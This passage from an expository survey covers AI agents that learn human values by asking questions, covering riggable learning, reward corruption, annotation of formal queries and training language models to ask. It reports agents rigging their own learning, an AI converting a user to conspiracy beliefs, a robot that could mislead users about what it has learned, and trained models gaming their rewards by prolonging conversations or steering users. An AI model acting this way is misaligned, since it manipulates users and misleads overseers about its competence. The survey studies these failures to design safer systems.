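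Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. In a simulated grid, the banker's goal was worth 10, the doctor's was worth 1, and each move cost 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct one. The agents that could influence their own learning went wrong in three ways:

- When the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, because only hearing the answer would change its goal. It earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.
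- When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither of them. It remained officially undecided and went for the money, expecting 4.9. By the correct goal it earned −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.
- When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, it asked the father because he was nearer. This process was unriggable, since asking either parent led to each goal half the time. The agent expected 5.2 but averaged only 2.45 by the correct goal.

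Armstrong and colleagues also proved that an agent with a riggable process may accept a result that is worse under *every* reward function it is considering, perhaps after relabelling the rewards. For example, it would accept a penalty to ask the mother even if the penalty counted under both goals.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened under some fixed policy. An agent told to "Maximise the reward function that we would have written in this envelope if we had never switched you on" would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope. Similarly, a dialogic agent could aim at the answers the user would have given to neutral questions. But someone would have to define "neutral", and a definition that excluded all influence would also exclude what the user learns from the conversation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while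 it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

The reduced game is uninfluenceable because h∗ is fixed before the first question. The full dialogic design is nearly uninfluenceable if the agent correctly models how its questions affect the answers. Kosoy's early rule of trusting later answers over earlier ones would be riggable if the agent applied it mechanically, because the agent could then persuade the user to adopt an easier goal.

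Treating answers as evidence removes the agent's motive to steer them, but the agent may still draw the wrong conclusion. Everitt and colleagues proved this by showing that for any account of the user's values and of how corruption distorts the signals, there is another in which the values are reversed and the distortion is reversed to match. Both accounts predict the same observations, but a policy that does well under one does equally badly under the other. Without some assumption about corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the maximum.

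A later version of Kosoy's theorem on Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning lets the advisor behave arbitrarily in corrupt states, but assumes that the agent can reach those states only by an action the uncorrupted advisor would never take. The agent delegates instead of taking such an action, so it never enters a corrupt state and the original guarantee still holds. The theorem also covers states that make the advisor only slightly worse, if the advisor avoids entering them strongly enough to account for all the later mistakes. For a dialogue, the equivalent condition would be that sensible users never expose themselves to anything that could mislead them, which isn't true of people who read advertisements for pleasure.

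### When influence changes what the user wants

In the gravel example, the user had a definite preference all along. If a conversation changes the user's values, the agent also has to decide which values to serve.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this influence by giving the person a "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions, that determines how they rate each event. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further showing at 100. An agent that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. An agent that uses only Bob's initial ratings will leave him alone, but if he is already a believer when they meet, it will keep him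 a believer.

Each of the eight standards compared either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the agent did nothing in many situations.

Subjective regret resembles the standard that uses initial ratings, but has the advantage of including the user's initial beliefs about their own possible mistakes. Bob would therefore want an agent that shows him the other side if he suspects he has been fooled, but not if he has no doubts. Kosoy's later model, which treats the user at each moment as a separate player, gives a similar result. In that model, a sceptical Bob refuses the first conspiracy theory and a believing Bob asks for another, so neither changes his views.

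Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same influence can look welcome if we keep the numbers and change the story. If we replace the conspiracy theories with opera, which Bob hates until he has heard enough of it, many people would approve of the AI's persistence. Any formal definition of manipulation therefore faces the problem that we can't always tell from ratings and transitions which influence is legitimate.

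Kosoy's formal language can refer to corruption directly, so the agent can ask the user in advance which influences would count as manipulation, much as it could ask about the switch from lawn to gravel. It would have to ask without slanting the question.

### Questions that show what the agent has learned

Questions can also influence users helpfully, by showing them what the asker has already worked out. A plumber who asks only about the colour of the taps has evidently decided where the pipes will go. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies robots whose questions inform their users in this way.

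Suppose a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The comparison that teaches it most may show one path that is low and stacks the dishes, and another that is high and drops them off somewhere else. Users who see this conclude, wrongly, that the robot is still confused about stacking. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question that maximises

information gain + λ × (the user's belief in an accurate summary of what the robot knows).

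The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. To predict the user's belief, the robot assumes that people expect its questions to vary only in what it is unsure about. In the dishes example, the robot would show two paths that differ in height but both end with a neat stack.

In an online study, 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal what the robot knew, and correctly identified which preferences it had and hadn't learned. Ten people then taught a real robot arm, once with questions chosen for information gain alone and once with the combined rule. They rated the combined rule's questions as easier and more revealing, and noticed no significant difference in how well the robot learned.

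A second group of ten could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions, but with the combined rule, people stopped after about six. With information gain alone, they answered all twelve and never judged the robot ready. In another task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the combined rule's questions noticed that it hadn't learned this, while those who answered questions chosen by information gain alone were unsure about everything.

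The groups were small, and the tasks had only two or three preferences to learn. Even so, the results show that asking the most informative question can waste the user's time by making further questions seem necessary. If each question also carries a risk of harm, unnecessary questions increase the total risk.

The method works because the robot predicts what its questions will make people believe, and it is honest only because its designers told it to aim for accurate beliefs. A robot with the same model of the user but a different target could ask only about carrying height, so that it appeared to have mastered stacking. A user who judged the robot by its questions would then put it to work too soon.

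## Putting formal questions into ordinary language

A user who misunderstands a question can answer it honestly and still mislead the agent. The older theories mostly leave this problem out. Inverse reinforcement learning needs no words, preference querying usually shows the user two options, and active learning theory assumes that each answer responds to the question the learner chose. In Kosoy's proposal, the wording is part of the dialogue, and the annotation is the part of the proposal with the least precedent in those fields.

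### From a formal query to an accepted question

The agent plans in the formal language F, so it has to attach every answer to a sentence of F. Suppose the robot needs the probability that at least nine of twelve rose bushes will have a living stem on 1 May if it waters them only when the soil is dry. The query might fill several pages when written in F, with "bush", "stem" and "living" defined in terms of what the robot can observe. Its annotation in ordinary language could be, "If I watered only when the soil was dry, how likely is it that most of the roses would survive the winter?"

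The user then has to judge the annotation and answer the question. A user who can't read F can't compare the two versions, so they can only judge the agent's argument that the versions match. Their acceptance is evidence that the annotation is faithful, but they may be mistaken.

Kosoy expects the agent and the user to build a shared vocabulary in stages. Once both understand "alive", the agent can use it to define "survive the winter", and then use that to define "a healthy bed". Some definitions consist of a formula and an explanation, while others rely on examples, as when the user points out weeds and the agent works out a general rule. When the agent learns from examples, Kosoy wants it to pick its rule from a fairly restricted family, so that the rule can't be an agent with its own goals. She also sees a strong connection with transparency research, which tries to explain to people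 how AI systems work internally.

Layered definitions keep later annotations short, but a mistake in one carries over to those built on it. If each definition has a 2 per cent chance of an unnoticed misunderstanding, independently of the others, a concept that rests on 20 definitions has only a 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, chance of being sound.

### Arguing against the annotation

An agent that has to convince its user that an annotation is right may learn to do so even when the annotation is wrong. Kosoy therefore has the agent also write the best case against each annotation. The idea comes from debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. For the roses, the agent might object that "most" means nine bushes here, when the user may be thinking of seven, and that a bush with one living stem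 counts as a survivor even if it never flowers again. Kosoy suggests that a Bayesian theory might justify this step. Each argument is evidence, so a user who hears only one side gets only selected evidence.

Some invented figures show the effect a rebuttal can have. Suppose 80 per cent of annotations are faithful, and the user accepts 95 per cent of the faithful ones and 20 per cent of the unfaithful ones. Then 5 per cent of accepted annotations are unfaithful, and the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average to get one accepted. If reading the rebuttal makes the user more suspicious, they might accept 75 per cent of faithful annotations and 5 per cent of unfaithful ones. The unfaithful share of accepted annotations would then fall to 1.6 per cent, and the average number of attempts would rise to 1.64.

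Some evidence suggests that debate helps human judges. In 2024 Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. People who followed a debate between two language models were right 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people who had no help. But both debaters could consult the text they disagreed about. No text records how a user will interpret a sentence, and an agent can't warn against a misreading it hasn't anticipated.

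### Testing the annotation on cases

Programmers and mathematicians face the reverse problem of finding a formal statement that captures what they intend. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. You can partly check an explanation in ordinary language by having a second translator, who hasn't seen the formal original, turn it back into formal language, and then comparing the two formal versions. This catches careless translations, but not a misreading that both translators share or one that only the user makes.

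Questions about concrete cases test how the user interprets a request. In 2022 Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft built a system that writes several candidate programs from a short description, then asks the programmer whether a possible output is right for a given input. Each reply eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. On a set of short programming problems with simulated users, the system's first choice was correct 48 per cent of the time with no questions, 70 per cent after one and 85 per cent after up to five.

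The same approach would suit annotations, and active learning theory applies to them almost directly. Suppose "surviving the winter" has eight reasonable formal readings. The agent can describe a bush that is alive at the root but has no living branches, and ask whether it counts as surviving. If each such case splits the remaining readings evenly, three cases identify the right one. This assumes that the user's reading is among the eight and that the user classifies each case correctly.

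### What a misunderstood answer costs

The reduced game leaves out misunderstandings. To add them, let ρ(q, n) be the query that the user takes annotation n to express when the agent means q. The user's answer is then

E(σ(ρ(q, n)); h∗)

instead of E(σ(q); h∗), and the agent has to infer the user's beliefs and their reading at the same time. If the user gives the roses a 40 per cent chance of "surviving", they may expect most of them to die. Or they may expect nearly all of them to live, but take "survive" to mean "flower again". No answer to that one question can distinguish the two.

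Misunderstandings also undermine the earlier query counts, such as the ten halving questions for 1,024 hypotheses. If 5 per cent of accepted annotations are unfaithful, and each leads to a wrong answer, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. With the rebuttals described above, that chance rises to 85 per cent, but the agent must write about 16 annotations instead of 12 or 13.

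The agent could also ask each question twice in different words, and a third time if the answers differ. That takes about 21 questions on average and raises the chance to 93 per cent if the misreadings are independent. But a user who misunderstands "survive" will misunderstand every question that contains the word.

Related questions can expose such a fault. Suppose the user says that a bush has a 0.4 chance of surviving, a 0.4 chance of flowering, and a 0.5 chance of being alive but not flowering. If "survive" means "be alive", the first answer should have been 0.9. The user's beliefs are coherent, and the contradiction comes from different readings of "survive". But if a user has consistently mistaken the east bed for the west bed, the answers will all fit together, and somebody has to point at a bed to discover the mistake.

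Annotations that the user rejects also use up time, so the agent needs to consider how likely the user is to accept a question as well as how much it would reveal. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) proposes such a rule for surveys, weighting each question's expected information gain by the probability of a response. Under this rule, a simple question worth 1 bit that users accept 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95, slightly more than the 0.9 for an intricate question worth 3 bits that they accept 30 per cent of the time. The rule counts a question as a success even if the user accepts it but misunderstands it.

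### Learning from whatever people say

Another approach is to let people talk as they like and have the agent translate. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had pairs of people play a game where one player steered a robot around a field of coloured shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth, and they could send any message after each round. The 104 teachers mostly evaluated what the robot had done ("Good job") or described the shapes ("yellow is bad"). Only 6 per cent of rounds included a message about what the robot should have done instead.

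Sumers and colleagues then built a program to take the learner's place. It measures how positive or negative a message is, works out which kinds of shape the message is about, and treats the measurement as a noisy reading of their value. For each kind of shape, it keeps an explicit distribution over possible values, a bell curve that starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. In the simplest version, the message "The light-blue squares are high valued" counts as a reading of +13, which moves the estimate for light-blue squares to 12.7 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.7. The estimate is very confident but too high, since no shape was worth more than 10. The program can still play well because it only has to decide which shapes to collect.

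In a second experiment, 148 new teachers each taught one of three programs. The simplest program averaged 34.7 per cent of the best possible score, and a neural network trained on the earlier games averaged 35.0. The third program, which treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and assumed that unmentioned features mattered less, averaged 42.8. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score, averaged 44.3. So ordinary remarks carry a lot of usable information, and much of it depends on unstated conventions of conversation. None of the programs asked questions, so active learning theory does not describe how fast they learn.

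### Words the agent has never heard

An agent can ask only about concepts it has. If its formal language has no term for a fungus that is killing the crop, none of its hypotheses about the user involve the fungus, and the realizability assumption fails.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that discovers such gaps and fills them by asking. The agent learns to grow barley from its own harvests and from an expert who sometimes suggests a better action. The expert writes in a formal language and may introduce at most one new word per message, because the number of ways to fit new factors into the agent's model grows enormously when several are added at once. Kosoy's layered vocabulary would have the same advantage.

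The agent detects misunderstandings by looking for contradictions. Suppose the expert recommends pesticide one season and advises against it the next, and the agent can see no difference between the two seasons. Since the expert is always truthful, the agent must be missing something, so it asks what was different. The expert might answer that the temperature was high, which adds a new concept to the agent's model. When two harvests with the same yield and protein earn different rewards, the agent asks what else matters, and may learn that its owner also cares about bad publicity.

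The agent also handles ambiguous advice by recording as certain only what holds under every reading. "Pesticide would have been better in these circumstances" might apply to every season with this soil and rainfall, or only to those with many insects. The agent therefore records only that pesticide earns more than the agent got in at least one situation matching what it saw. The same principle would help with annotations. Any rose that flowers is alive, so whichever way the user understood "survive", an answer of 0.4 means that they give the roses at least a 40 per cent chance of staying alive. If the robot needs to act only when that chance is below 30 per cent, it doesn't have to find out what the user meant.

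Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten random decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no factors and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent began with two of the factors, and a simulated expert helped it over 3,000 steps. On its best problem, the agent's final policy fell short of the optimum by 0.34 on average, compared with 1.85 for an agent that never extended its vocabulary. On its worst problem, the gaps were 0.97 and 3.05. An agent that knew all 21 factors from the start came within 0.08 and 0.03 of the optimum on these two problems. A less patient expert, who could send as many as 15 times more messages, did not improve the final policy.

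This agent keeps probabilities for how the factors affect one another. When it learns of a new factor, it assigns a small probability to that factor mattering. It asks a question when it detects one of a few kinds of gap, and doesn't try to find the most informative question. The theorems about query complexity assume a fixed set of hypotheses, so they don't cover this agent. The agent also depends on an expert who never errs, but real users sometimes contradict themselves even when no hidden factor explains it.

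Pointing can show what a new word refers to when a definition can't. *Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding* (Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes a shop robot that hears the word "rambutan" for the first time and asks the teacher to show it one. The learner also uses the logic of words such as "every". If the teacher points to two of ten fruits and says "Here is every rambutan", the learner gains two positive examples and eight negative ones. Asking carries a penalty, but picking the wrong object carries a larger one, and the learner discovers from experience when to ask. In tests with coloured shapes, learners that used this logic needed less data than learners that ignored it.

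### Language models that ask the questions

Large language models can phrase a question about almost anything. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas used one to interview people about what they wanted in tasks such as recommending articles and making moral judgements, a method they called *generative active task elicitation*. The model generated its own questions, which were either open-ended or about invented borderline cases. The answers were often more informative than people's own written instructions or labelled examples, and people found that the interviews took less effort. They also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

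Language models can write fluent questions that aren't informative, so later systems have combined them with the selection rules of preference querying. Kunal Handa and colleagues (2024) built the design closest to a formal query with an annotation. A language model first proposes the features that might matter. A Bayesian program keeps a distribution over how much the user cares about each feature and picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. The language model then puts that comparison into words. In a study with real users, this did better than either approach alone. But the user doesn't check the wording, so a bad translation goes unnoticed.

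*BED-LLM* (2025) derives the probabilities from the language model's own predictions, without a separate program. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) includes a shopping assistant whose hypotheses are the products a customer might want. The assistant works out how informative a question would be by using a language model to estimate how likely each answer is if the customer wants a given product. Choosing questions this way made the assistant more likely to find the right product.

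These systems use the same calculations as active learning, but without its guarantees. The bounds for greedy questioning require a complete list of hypotheses, a fixed set of questions and correct predictions of the answers. Language models supply some or all of these, and may get them wrong. For example, a model may predict that anyone who wants a moisturising shampoo will say they have dry hair. If a customer wants it for another reason and says their hair isn't dry, the assistant becomes less likely to recommend it.

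### Dialogues that change the answer

Many of these experiments use language models as the users, but Blair, Larson and Law (2025) worked with 30 people in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In the first of two studies, 21 participants taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a game where four farmers pick apples. Each person judged a few examples and explained their judgements. The system guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others to consider, and asked for a reaction. It then asked about the case it was least sure how to classify. Afterwards, a language model used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

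It agreed with the participants' own judgements 68 per cent of the time (adjusted for how common each verdict was), against 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. A small neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person reached 79 per cent in that study, so the dialogue's advantage is that it needs few examples. In the apple game, the same kind of network reached only 59 per cent, and one trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance because people's ideas of respect differed so much.

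The system has no explicit distribution over hypotheses, only the language model's probability for each verdict. Picking the most uncertain case is the rule that sent the learner to jail in the earlier grid world, and it has the same weakness here if a person's verdicts on some cases are close to random.

Several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the labels reflected their revised views. Part of the 9-point gain may therefore have come from the system influencing the standard that Blair and colleagues used to judge it. People often form clearer preferences when they reflect, and the change may have been an improvement. But an agent that counts queries towards a fixed h∗ cannot represent that change.

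### Training a model to ask

Designers could instead train a model by rewarding it whenever a conversation ends well, and let it discover which questions help. In tests reported in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards rose during training while the questions stayed uninformative or got worse. A model is rewarded for a good question only if it uses the answer well, and it can learn to use answers only if its questions get informative ones. Zou and colleagues proved that when a model is poor at both, each training step can improve its questions only in proportion to how well it already absorbs answers, so it may stay stuck for a long time.

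In one experiment, a model had to interview a simulated patient and then choose the right answer to a medical question. When Zou and colleagues replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown", the untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.5, while the trained model's score fell only from 61 to 55.5. The trained model was better at the task but relied less on what the patient told it.

Their remedy gives credit to individual steps. It marks each question by whether the reply revealed anything new, and each revision of the model's beliefs by whether its confidence in the right answer increased. In one task, the model learned a user's tastes by comparing two items on three attributes at a time. A comparison counted as informative if neither item was better on all three, since otherwise every possible user would give the same answer. The success rate on this task rose from 18 to 80 per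 cent. Across models and tasks, the remedy beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. But the individual figures are noisy. When the experimenters reversed half the marks at random, so that they carried no information, the model still scored 30 per cent on the user-tastes task.

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) reward a model for becoming more confident of the truth as it plays Twenty Questions. After each reply, they measure the probability b that the model assigns to the secret word and reward any increase in log b. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way found the word in 33.7 per cent of test games, compared with 24.4 per cent for the same model trained on results alone and 14.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 100 times its size but did not have this training. Because the method doesn't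 penalise decreases, a model can earn extra reward by losing confidence and regaining it. If its confidence goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and up to 0.2 again, it collects twice the reward it would for going to 0.2 and staying there, apart from a small penalty for extra turns.

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that loophole by counting decreases as well. A separate classifier estimates what type of user the model is talking to, and the model's bonus reward at each turn is the change in the probability it assigns to the true type. This is potential shaping with the agent's belief in place of the state, so in theory the bonus speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The bonus does not limit how many questions that policy asks.

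Wan and colleagues also tested other rewards. If there are two types of user and the classifier is 90 per cent sure of the right one, a reward for accuracy above chance gives the model 0.4 at every turn. The model therefore gets more reward by dragging out the conversation, which it did in their experiments. A reward for certainty, whether or not the classifier was right, produced what they call "controlling behavior". When a simulated student said they learned best from stories, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities, apparently because that made the student easier to classify.

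Another language model compared the conversations of a teacher rewarded for changes in accuracy with those of an ordinarily trained teacher. It judged the rewarded teacher's conversations better personalised in 75 per cent of comparisons, but better overall in only 40 per cent. When the reward was based on the logarithm of the probability, the figures were 74 per cent for personalisation and 57.5 per cent for overall quality.

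A third method is imitation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to copy a Bayesian agent that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The skill did not transfer to tasks left out of training, which suggests that the model learned good questions for particular problems but not how to work out good questions for new ones.

| System | Explicit distribution over hypotheses | How it chooses questions |
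|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | The language model decides |
| Handa and colleagues | Yes, over how much each feature matters | Information gain |
| *BED-LLM* | Yes, derived from the language model's predictions | Information gain |
| *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* | Yes, over candidate products | Information gain |
| Blair and colleagues | No | The case it is least sure how to classify |
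| Zou and colleagues | In part; the model states its estimates | Learned from results and from marks for each step |
| Auzina and colleagues | No, only a probability for the right answer | Learned from results and from increases in that probability |
| Wan and colleagues | Yes, over user types, in a separate classifier | Learned from ratings and from changes in the classifier's accuracy |
| *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* | In the Bayesian agent it copies | Imitates the choice with the highest information gain |

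The belief-based rewards can be computed only if someone knows the right answer during training. This is easy in Twenty Questions but impossible for a real user's values, so designers train on simulated users. Auzina and colleagues checked that their model still did well when larger language models answered its questions. But a simulated user built from a language model learned its vocabulary from much the same text as the model questioning it. It will rarely use "survive" to mean "flower again", so a model trained on such users gets little practice at noticing when a person uses the word that way.
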